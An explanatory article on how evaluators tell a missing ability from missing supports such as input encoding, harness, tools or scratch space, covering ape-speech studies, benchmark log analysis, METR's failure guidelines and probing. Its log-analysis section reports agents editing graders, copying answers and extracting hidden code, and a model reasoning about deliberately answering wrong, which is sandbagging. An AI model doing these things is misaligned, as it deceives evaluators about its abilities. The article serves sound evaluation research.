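# Attributing AI Failures to Missing Peripherals or Missing Cognition

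## What is the difference between lacking an ability and lacking the means to use it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system may fail a test because it lacks the ability the test is meant to measure, or because it lacks something it needs to use that ability, such as an image it can make out, room to write down its working, a calculator, or a memory of what it did a minute ago. Here, *cognition* is the processing ability the tester wants to measure, and a *peripheral* is anything else the system needs to do the task.

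The distinction matters when developers and governments test AI systems for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers. A failed test is reassuring only if the system lacked the skill itself, not just the means to use it. People also overestimate a system when they credit it with work that its equipment did.

Psychologists ran into the same problem decades earlier, when they tried to teach apes to talk.

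### Apes, throats and brains

In 1947 the psychologist Keith Hayes and his wife Catherine adopted an infant chimpanzee, named her Viki, and started teaching her words when she was five months old (The New York Times, 2024). She needed five months to make even the crudest sounds reliably on command, according to *Viki says “Mama, Papa, and Cup”*, Mississippi State University's archive page for the couple's films. After six years in a human family she could say at most four recognisable words. Yet she recognised 35 to 40 spoken words, according to *Language Instruction in the Laboratory*, a book chapter on the ape experiments. Her difficulty may simply have been with producing speech.

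The psychologists Allen and Beatrice Gardner suspected that chimpanzees cannot control their lips and tongue well enough to speak, so they taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. National Geographic (1978) reported that she learned 34 signs in 22 months, more than eight times Viki's spoken vocabulary. Comparing two animals with different teachers is not a controlled experiment, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to low intelligence in Viki.

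The standard explanation for why the mouth failed was anatomy, based on a 1969 study in which Philip Lieberman and colleagues modelled a monkey's vocal tract, mainly from a cast of one dead animal, and found that it could produce only a narrow range of sounds. In 2016 the biologist Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues took X-ray video of three living macaques calling, eating and yawning. They traced the most extreme shapes the vocal tract took and used a computer to estimate the vowels those shapes would produce, as the Princeton Alumni Weekly describes. The range was eight times as large as the 1969 estimate. Fitch, de Boer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Response to Lieberman on “Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready”* that human listeners readily told apart five vowels from within this range, and that five is the most common number of vowels in human languages. The 2016 team concluded that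 macaques have a vocal tract adequate for speech but lack the brain to control it.

Lieberman (2017), in *Comment on “Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready”*, objected that the model monkey still could not produce the vowels of "see", "do" and "ma", which are unusually hard to mishear. In a 1952 experiment with more than 10,000 trials, listeners misheard the vowel of "see" twice and the vowels within a monkey's range hundreds of times. Monkey speech would therefore be harder to follow. Fitch and colleagues replied that they had only never observed a monkey making those vowels, and that their method could not support strong claims about inability. They also denied that a language needs those particular vowels. They seem to be right on the narrow point that anatomy does not explain the complete absence of speech, since a speaker with indistinct vowels can still talk.

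The brain explanation may also have been premature, at least for chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech*, Ekström, Gannon and colleagues (2024) found old footage of two chimpanzees, Johnny and Renata, apparently saying "mama". They played one utterance from each to 61 listeners, who believed they were hearing people with speech disorders, and "m" was the consonant the listeners wrote down most often. Ekström and colleagues infer that chimpanzees have the neural building blocks for speech. Eight usable recordings of one word are weak support for that inference, and in the film Renata's handler taps her chin as a cue. Still, even a little footage can cast doubt on the claim that no ape can learn to voice a syllable. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution*, a review of the comparative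 evidence, now credits great apes with the vocal control that language requires.

### Competence and performance

Linguistics has terms for this difference. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the knowledge underlying a capacity, from *performance*, the behaviour that shows it under particular conditions. English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" even though they know the past tense is "swam". They also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

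In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone uses these examples to argue for "species-fair" comparison. Researchers who study infants or chimpanzees routinely ask whether some incidental limit, such as clumsy hands, kept the creature from showing what it knows, but researchers who compare machines with people mostly hadn't been asking this. Firestone suggests three remedies: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

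Image-recognition networks will confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as "crossword puzzle", where people would describe grey bars and swirls. But the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and the list has no entry for "looks a bit like a crossword but isn't one". Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, asking them to pick a label for the noise from "crossword puzzle", "school bus", "bagel" and "starfish". People then tended to agree with the network more often than chance would predict. This result is modest and leaves room for real differences in vision, but it does mean that some of the strangeness in the network's answers came from the response format.

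A fair test can also show that an ability is missing. After Washoe, another project raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language from infancy. He learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Changing the output channel to signing therefore lets a chimpanzee use many more words, but on this evidence it doesn't provide grammar. Firestone's equivalent example for machines is judging whether two shapes are the same or different. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition design of the 2010s, on this task, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Poor eyesight didn't explain the failure, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and even ducklings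 can manage similar tasks. Firestone concludes that those networks lacked the ability, though he allows that a more accommodating test might show otherwise.

Researchers disagree about whether people and models should take identical tests or tests adapted to each, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on evaluating AI models. Those who favor identical tests have a reasonable worry, because any accommodation might help too much. But it can be surprisingly hard to tell whether two tests are identical, and for language models it takes some knowledge of how they work.

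### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Separate software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are often several letters or digits long and come from a fixed list. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a list of about fifty thousand. The model receives a number for each token instead of its letters.

It then runs a *forward pass*, a fixed sequence of calculations, layer after layer, using billions of stored values called weights. The pass produces, for every token on the list, a probability that it comes next. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next pass. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. Picking tokens this way is called *sampling*, a term also used for getting any output from a model.

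A standard model uses the same number of layers in each pass, whether the question is the capital of France or a ten-step proof. Some problems are serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the step before, and a long enough series won't fit into one pass. The model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result into the text, where the next pass can use it as input. These written steps are called a *chain of thought*. Since 2024, developers have sold *reasoning models*, which they train to write long chains of thought before answering.

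A model can take into account only the text that fits in its *context window*, which is limited in size. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, so it starts each new conversation without any memory of earlier ones unless somebody saves the old text and feeds it back in.

The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, keeps its history and carries out its actions. It also supplies *tools*. A language model can't operate a calculator directly, but it can write a request in an agreed format, and the harness then runs the calculation and pastes the result into the text. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the model's weights. A *prompt* is the text that a user or a harness puts in front of the model, and it doesn't change them.

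A model can have the ability a test measures and still give a bad answer. The input can hide necessary information, as when a question is about the letters in a word but the model receives only a token number. The architecture, or network design, limits how much the model can calculate per pass and how much text fits in its window. The harness may cut an answer short, discard notes, or provide no calculator.

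Failures caused by training are hard to classify, because a model's abilities also come from training. Still, a model can have a skill in its weights and not apply it to a given kind of question. Or it may have learned nothing about its own equipment. *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies*, a comment on an online forum, suggests that this is common in large language models (LLMs). The people who wrote the training text nearly always had good eyesight and a working memory, so a model trained on it behaves as if it had both, and will insist on a wrong description of a picture. Similarly, colour-blind people can go years without noticing that they are colour-blind. The comment offers this as a default guess and reports no experiment.

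### How a failure can mislead

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf give the fullest account of how researchers misread such failures. They first restate Chomsky's distinction between performance and competence so that it applies to machines without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

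They mainly object to what they call *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence. Auxiliary factors are things outside the ability under test that lower the score, and some are demands of the task. Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether language models track grammar. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also checked directly which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The direct check often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a model can fail at it while handling grammar correctly.

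A shortage of computation can also cause a failure. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can loop through some of its layers any number of times before producing a word. In one test sentence, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because the *something* were too big, and the model had to identify the *something*. It favoured "jars" with few loops but settled on "glow sticks" with more. The weights and the question had not changed, so the early error is weak evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

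The last kind is interference, where the obstacle is in the weights alongside the ability. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five makes two. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with new sums until further training removed them.

Unequal test conditions can also make it harder to tell a missing ability from missing means to use it. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs across deeply nested clauses. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. With a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen.

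Under Millière and Rathkopf's test, an auxiliary demand must actually lower the score and be conceptually independent of the ability in question. People will disagree about independence. For example, Webb and colleagues found that models scored at or above the human average on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the scores fell, and they concluded that the models had no general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count positions in a list, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People have to keep count too, but they find it easy with the list in front of them. No definition of "analogy" will settle whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy, but if Webb and colleagues are right, the score should recover when the model has a reliable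 way to count.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe *mechanistic chauvinism*, the habit of dismissing a model's successful solution because people would have solved the problem differently. Suppose a network has learned a method of addition that works on any numbers but resembles nothing taught in school. It can add, whereas a network that has only stored a huge table of sums cannot, because it has no answer for a sum missing from the table. On this view, ability depends on how far the method generalises. This seems right, though it makes testing harder, since the table and the general method give the same answers on every sum in the table.

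### The two errors, and why they are not symmetrical

Evaluators can wrongly blame a model for failures caused by missing equipment, or wrongly credit it with what the equipment did, like a teacher who gives top marks to a student with hidden answers. It is also unclear how much credit Renata deserves for saying "mama," because nobody knows what she would have said without the tap on the chin. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against undeserved credit. They suspect that this comes from a well-meant wish to avoid seeing human qualities in a machine.

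In a July 2020 post, the writer Gwern Branwen reminded users of GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (Gwern, 2020). Saying that a model can do something means that at least one prompt, with some choice of settings, gets it to do so. One success establishes this, but a hundred failures rule out only the prompts and settings that were tried. Researchers now use *elicitation* to mean trying to get a model to show the most it can do.

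Branwen's essay *GPT 3* (2020) compares the tester to a psychologist giving a child an IQ test. The child is unlikely to score high by accident but can easily score low because they are frightened, bored or working in a foreign language. The essay also describes how Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, but filtered them through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on a modified version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

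The slogan needs two qualifications. A success can be luck, particularly on a yes-or-no question, or the answer may have been in the training text or the prompt, so sampling proves presence only after someone has ruled these out. And if failure never counted as evidence, nobody could ever conclude that a system lacks an ability, which can't be right. In practice, Branwen did treat failure as evidence. On parity problems, which ask whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, GPT-3's probabilities for the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained. Branwen read this as no sign of learning from the examples. As in the case of Nim, failures become stronger evidence as testers rule out other explanations, but they never quite amount to proof.

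### Where the system ends

This distinction assumes that we can tell what belongs to the system from what is merely attached to it, but where that line falls depends on which ability is in question. The brain controls the larynx, so Fitch and colleagues seem to have traced the fault to the centre rather than the periphery. That holds if the question is whether a monkey can speak. But if the question is whether an ape can learn a language, control of the larynx is just a means of output, as peripheral as the throat, and signing bypasses both.

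Whether a chain of thought counts as a language model's own reasoning depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Someone who takes the system to be a single forward pass will see the chain of thought as outside help, like pen and paper for a student who can't do a problem in her head, but it is part of the model's reasoning if the system includes the text the model writes. The second view fits reasoning models better, since their developers train them to work that way. Attaching a calculator raises the old philosophical question of whether external devices can be part of a mind. Millière and Rathkopf think the boundary depends on what one is trying to explain, so it can't be fixed in advance, and they expect researchers to revise it as they learn more about the mechanism.

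The claim that a model can't do something is incomplete unless it specifies which system failed: the weights in one pass, the model with room to write out intermediate steps, or the model in a particular harness with particular tools. Branwen's essay mentions simple maths problems that GPT-3 got wrong in a single step but got right when a prompt recast them as a dialogue. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether GPT-3 solves such problems without either having made a mistake.

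## How do researchers find out which part failed?

Once a tester has specified which system failed, they still have to find the part at fault. The most direct way is to keep the model and the test questions the same, change one other thing, and run the test again.

### Changing one part at a time

In an invented example, a model wins 10% of its puzzle games. The tester suspects that it loses because it receives the board as a picture it can barely make out and has nowhere to keep notes between moves. The win rate rises to 30% when the tester sends the board as text, to 20% when the tester keeps the picture but adds a notepad, and to 80% with both changes.

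The gain from making the board readable depends on whether the model already has the notepad. Fixing the board first adds 20 points, from 10% to 30%, while fixing it after adding the notepad adds 60 points, from 20% to 80%. The gains differ because notes about an unreadable board are nearly useless, and a clear view of the board doesn't help much if the model forgets its plan. Of the total gain of 70 points, 20 come from the board alone, 10 come from the notepad alone, and the other 40 appear only when the model has both.

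A standard way to divide the credit is the *Shapley value*, from game theory. It is the average of what a part adds over every order in which the tester could have added the parts. Two parts have only two orders, so the board gets (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 points and the notepad gets (10 + 50) / 2 = 30. The shares add up to the full 70, which is much of the method's appeal. But splitting the 40 shared points equally is only a convention, and repairing the board would actually add either 20 points without the notepad or 60 with it.

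If the question is whether the model can play the game, the 80% matters more than how the credit is divided. The worst mistake would be to test each repair alone, see gains of 20 and 10 points, and conclude that the model is bad at the game.

To avoid that mistake, researchers have to test combinations of parts, and each added part doubles the number of combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five harness parts (tools, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning) around a small model with 8 billion weights. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, tools raised the score by 17.7 percentage points and planning lowered it by 2.9, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added.

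The losses were larger on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The best combination was tools, reasoning and reflection, which scored 43%. Adding memory barely changed the score (42%), but adding planning as well lowered it to 24%, about the same as with tools alone. These scores come from only 100 questions, and the highest of 32 noisy scores is probably inflated by chance, so the true loss may be smaller. Still, a tester who gave this model every aid would have badly underestimated it.

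*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tests whether the credit a part receives reflects how well it works. It compares Shapley values for planning, reasoning and action on algebra problems with the marks that another language model gave for the same work. The correlations were 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67 respectively, which is decent agreement if that model's marks are reliable.

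Changing one part may do more than the tester intended, and no amount of averaging can remove this problem. Whoever turns a picture into text may solve part of the puzzle in the process, so some researchers test seeing and solving separately. A notepad may come with instructions that amount to a hint.

### Reading the logs

Testers can look at what happened during failed attempts to decide what to repair. This is especially useful for *agents*, systems in which a model takes many actions towards a goal. An agent's log contains what the harness gave the model, each action and error message, the final answer, and how the grader marked it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody can interpret a pass or a fail without this record. They read hundreds of logs from prominent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks)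 and compared the patterns with reports from organisations that test AI systems.

Some scores were too high because the agent had found the answer. Web-browsing agents meant to research a question found the benchmark's dataset online and copied from it. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents found published solutions containing the exact answer strings. On SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software, agents looked up a later version of the code that already contained the fix. In other cases, agents edited the scoring program so that it reported success.

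Scores could be too low in at least as many ways as they could be too high. In many agent tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages that the standard harness lacked. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, the grader was too strict about numerical answers, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

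Sometimes a model fails because it doesn't try. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found that models had refused some hacking tasks outright and quietly stopped working on others, and that the test had recorded both as failures. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" on science questions to avoid the consequences of scoring too well. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Other agents run out of time or tokens, which is a common problem in security tests.

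Kirgis and colleagues then applied the method to τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent has to look things up in a database, change bookings and follow a written policy. They used results from 13 models and scored each model by the share of tasks it got right on all five attempts.

Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of the last eight, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price. When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, and they concluded that the benchmark had under-elicited the agents' performance by nearly 50%.

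The benchmark was clearly broken, but "nearly 50%" is a rough estimate of how much the faults affected the score. If the average score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, it must have been only 1.6% on the 25 faulty ones. The score doubled because Kirgis and colleagues removed a half that the agents almost never passed. They didn't repair those tasks and run them again, so the agents might have done better or worse on working versions than on the tasks that remained. The search also began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and the judges looked only for undeserved failures, so removing the tasks it found was very unlikely to lower the score.

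Readers of logs also disagree. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, 20 of which were also on the list Kirgis and colleagues made by hand. Of two language models, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Both caught nearly everything on the manual list, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were for tasks that the human readers considered sound.

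Researchers can use logs to find differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the valid tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy forbade. An airline would want to know about that difference.

But a log can't establish a cause by itself. An agent that hit a tool error and then failed might have failed anyway, and the model may have caused the error itself, for example by writing the request in the wrong format. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment. The missing packages are a good example of how to move from a log to a causal claim, because Transluce fixed the problem and the score went up.

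### Sorting the failures

Testers can't repair and rerun everything, so they need a rule for the failures that remain. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published guidelines that divide failures by how easy they would be to fix. Testers first work on practice tasks, then run the final test on different tasks.

| Kind of failure | Examples | What the evaluator does |
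|---|---|---|
| *Spurious*: easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The harness cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its token budget left | Fix the problem and rerun, patch the error and continue, or count the run as a success |
| *Real*: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept, or struggles to use information from earlier in the task | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but let failures on the final test stand |
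| *Tradeoff*: easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool can't handle one particular website | Either treat it as spurious, or fix the main problems on the practice tasks and let later failures stand |

METR counts some failed runs as successes because it wants to estimate what people could achieve with a model after moderate effort, without doing all of that work itself. A thief could retrain a stolen model, and the public could try thousands of prompts on a released one. If a little fine-tuning would remove a refusal, then that refusal is not evidence of safety.

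METR's guidelines suggest how to tell a bad habit from a missing ability. A habit tends to produce the same mistake in the same direction, and an attentive person with no special expertise can spot and correct it. For example, if a model always underestimates how many tokens an approach will use, a line in the prompt may be enough to correct it. If its guesses are too low about as often as they are too high, METR treats the failure as a missing ability.

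However, METR's "real" failures include not only failures of cognition but also those caused by poor harnesses and tools, if better ones would take a lot of work to build or identify. One of METR's examples is a long task where it is hard to fit everything the model needs to remember into its context window. A better memory system might solve that, which would make the missing part a peripheral. Similarly, METR classes bad mental arithmetic as a real failure when the task leaves no alternative, but as a tradeoff when the model could have written a program instead. The scheme sorts failures by how much work they would take to fix, which is useful to know about a dangerous model but doesn't identify the cause.

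METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and said it had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or behave as expected. In its overview of the guidelines, METR also warns that misclassified failures can make the estimate too high or too low, and that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of labour. As a check, the guidelines suggest having another team try to improve the score substantially. If that team succeeds easily, the first team probably mistook fixable failures for real ones.

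In November 2025, METR used part of the scheme when it estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR reviewed failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed equipment the agent didn't have. Leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. It also raised the earlier GPT-5's estimate by a similar proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

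METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had investigated only failed runs. It would have missed faulty tasks that let runs pass when they should have failed. The exercise also covered only broken tasks, which are the easiest failures to classify. It didn't test the harder distinction between a habit and a missing ability.

Researchers also need to classify undeserved passes, and their choice can greatly change the result. METR usually marks a run as a failure if the model cheated. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this affected 14 runs and lowered the time horizon by about an hour. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

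Both figures depend on an assumption about whether the model could have done the task honestly, since one counts cheating runs as failures and the other counts them as successes. The model never made an honest attempt in those runs, so they are poor evidence either way. Running the task again with the loophole closed would be more informative.

### Making the test less demanding

The obstacle may also be the format of the test. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements *task demands*. The grammar experiment described earlier was part of a larger study of task demands in models, which did better when researchers read off their probabilities than when researchers asked them a question.

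In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether task demands reduce performance more in weaker models, as they do in younger children. They gave 13 openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, four kinds of test, each in a more and a less demanding version.

Two of the tests compared writing an answer with choosing one. In the first, the model had to continue a pattern of digits. The other used trick questions. For example, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat? The tempting answer is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. In the demanding version, the model wrote out its answer. In the easier version, Hu and Frank checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

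The remaining two tests, one of which was the grammar test, compared asking a model about language with measuring its predictions directly. In the other, Hu and Frank either asked the model which word was most likely to come next in a passage or looked up the probability it gave to the actual word. These models are trained to predict the next word, so the direct measurement adds almost nothing to the task.

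The less demanding versions generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for digit patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for the trick questions. Some models were exceptions, such as the Pythia family, where the gap between writing and choosing stayed about the same at every size. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. The less demanding versions gave better results earlier in training.

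Failing the same test is weaker evidence that a small model lacks an ability than that a large one does. This also complicates claims that an ability appears only above a certain size, because part of the improvement may come from handling the test's format better.

Hu and Frank say that a test with fewer demands is a purer measure of ability, though not necessarily easier. This is convincing for word prediction but less so for the trick questions, where coming up with an answer is arguably part of solving the problem, and a model could favour $1.50 over $3 without working anything out. Choosing an answer can also be harder than writing one. In a study by West and colleagues, models often did better at writing answers, which Hu and Frank suspect is because the options were deliberately confusing. They concede that their idea of a task demand is informal, so a tester who lowers the demands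 still has to argue that the new version measures the same ability.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the information in the model's internal calculations instead of its answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to find out whether models hold facts that they don't state.

The researchers needed a definition of knowledge that would apply equally to a model's outputs and its internal calculations. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers, paired every right answer with every wrong one, and calculated the share of pairs in which a given scoring method ranked the right answer higher. A share of 1 means the method ranked every right answer above every wrong one. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a method that uses its internal calculations achieves a higher share than any method that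 uses only its output probabilities.

The internal method was a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues gave the model a question and a proposed answer, then had the probe use the numbers from one of the model's layers to estimate whether the answer was correct. They trained the probe on separate questions so that it couldn't learn the tested facts itself. The output methods included measuring the probability that the model would produce the answer, and the probability that it would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

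The test used about 1,700 questions on four subjects: who somebody married, who made a product, who wrote a book, and which label released a record. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. The probe beat every output method for every model and subject, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama.

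In one example, the question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses". Yet the probe ranked both Volvo answers above all four wrong ones. In 9% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate. Branwen's warning that sampling can't prove the absence of knowledge seems to apply even to a thousand samples.

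The model can clearly use some of the information that the probe can read. Asking a model whether a proposed answer was true worked better than any other output method, and it requires no access to the model's internal workings. These models can therefore recognise some facts that they have trouble producing, much as people recognise a name they couldn't recall.

The rest is harder to credit to the model. The probe learned from labelled examples which internal patterns go with correct answers, but the model's own later layers may not use those patterns. The probe might also have picked up a general sign of plausibility instead of the fact itself. Gekhman and colleagues partly address this second problem by having the probe rank many plausible answers to the same question, which is harder than telling true statements from false ones in general.

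Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the hidden knowledge could improve the models' answers. Answering in the ordinary way, the models were right 21.2% of the time. When the probe picked the best of 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. When the researchers added the correct answer wherever the samples lacked it, accuracy reached 32.0%. Most of the potential gain therefore depended on the researchers supplying the answer. Even the smaller gain required the probe, so it doesn't show that the model can use the information unaided.

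Researchers could get better evidence by changing the model's internal activity and seeing whether its answer changes. Gekhman and colleagues mention earlier studies in which such "steering" got models to answer correctly where they had previously failed. Researchers could also fine-tune the model, though it can be hard to rule out that the extra training taught it something new.

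## Why do language models get sums wrong that they can work out in steps?

Arithmetic is convenient for studying why models fail, because every question has one right answer and a tester can generate as many questions as they like. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that GPT-4 failed at multiplying two four-digit numbers. The cause could be how the digits reach the model, how much a single forward pass can calculate, or what the model learned in training.

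### One multiplication in full

To multiply 4,738 by 6,295, the school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which makes sixteen small products. It then adds the products that belong to the same place in the answer, starting from the right, and carries whatever doesn't fit into one digit.

| Place | Digit products | Sum | Carried in | Total | Digit written | Carried out |
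|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8×5 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Tens | 3×5, 8×9 | 87 | 4 | 91 | 1 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 7×5, 3×9, 8×2 | 78 | 9 | 87 | 7 | 8 |
| Thousands | 4×5, 7×9, 3×2, 8×6 | 137 | 8 | 145 | 5 | 14 |
| Ten thousands | 4×9, 7×2, 3×6 | 68 | 14 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Hundred thousands | 4×2, 7×6 | 50 | 8 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| Millions | 4×6 | 24 | 5 | 29 | 9 | 2 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

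The answer is 29,825,710. The digits at either end are much easier to get than those in the middle. The final 0 depends only on 8×5, and rounding to 4,700 × 6,300 gives the 29 at the front. But the 5 in the thousands place depends on ten of the sixteen digit products and a chain of three carries, with no obvious shortcut.

A model that has to answer immediately writes the leftmost digits first, but carries run from right to left. The text doesn't contain the products or carries, so the network has to compute them internally, within its fixed number of layers, before it writes the digit that depends on them.

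A model that is allowed to write out its working can split 4,738 × 6,295 into four easier products: 4,738 × 5 = 23,690, 4,738 × 90 = 426,420, 4,738 × 200 = 947,600 and 4,738 × 6,000 = 28,428,000. It can then add these one at a time, writing 450,110, then 1,397,710, then 29,825,710. This takes dozens of passes instead of the handful needed to answer directly, but each pass has little to compute because it can use the earlier results in the text.

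### How the digits reach the model

In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received long numbers in chunks of up to three digits, counted from the left. For example, 8302080 arrived as 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 as 352, 945 and 6. Their sum, 11831536, has one more digit, so the model had to write it as 118, 315 and 36. The chunks of the answer therefore covered different place values from the chunks of the numbers being added.

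In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) fixed this by adding commas. Writing 8,302,080 makes the software group the digits from the right, so that thousands line up with thousands. On 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Commas probably helped because they changed how the digits were grouped. Their familiarity in written numbers doesn't explain the improvement, since dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well. Commas also add tokens, which give the model extra computation, but accuracy did not recover when Singh and Strouse added spaces instead or put separators at the old boundaries, counted from the left.

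The errors fit this explanation. When the answer was longer than both of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 got only about 8% of the ungrouped sums right. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth, where the second chunk begins, wrong. The number of carries, which makes a sum hard for people, made no clear difference.

GPT-3.5 could also insert the commas itself. When the examples in the prompt showed it how to copy out the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem came with commas. Using commas only in the answer helped less. The model could evidently add, but the encoding of the numbers, a peripheral, was causing errors.

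But tokenization can't fully explain these errors. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama split numbers into single digits, and so did the small networks that Bai and colleagues failed to teach multiplication.

### Writing the working down

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google trained language models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. One task was to evaluate a polynomial, such as 3x² + 2x − 5, for a given x. The fine-tuned model got 32% right when it answered directly and 51% with the scratchpad.

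A year later Jason Wei and colleagues found that large models didn't need the extra training. Their paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, the largest PaLM model scored 18% when the examples gave only the answers and 57% when they also showed the reasoning. Small models gained little and tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

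Later in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the sentence "Let's think step by step" instead of worked examples, which raised its GSM8K score from 10% to 41%. The sentence contains no mathematics, so the steps must have come from the model. This largely rules out the possibility that worked examples teach the model the method.

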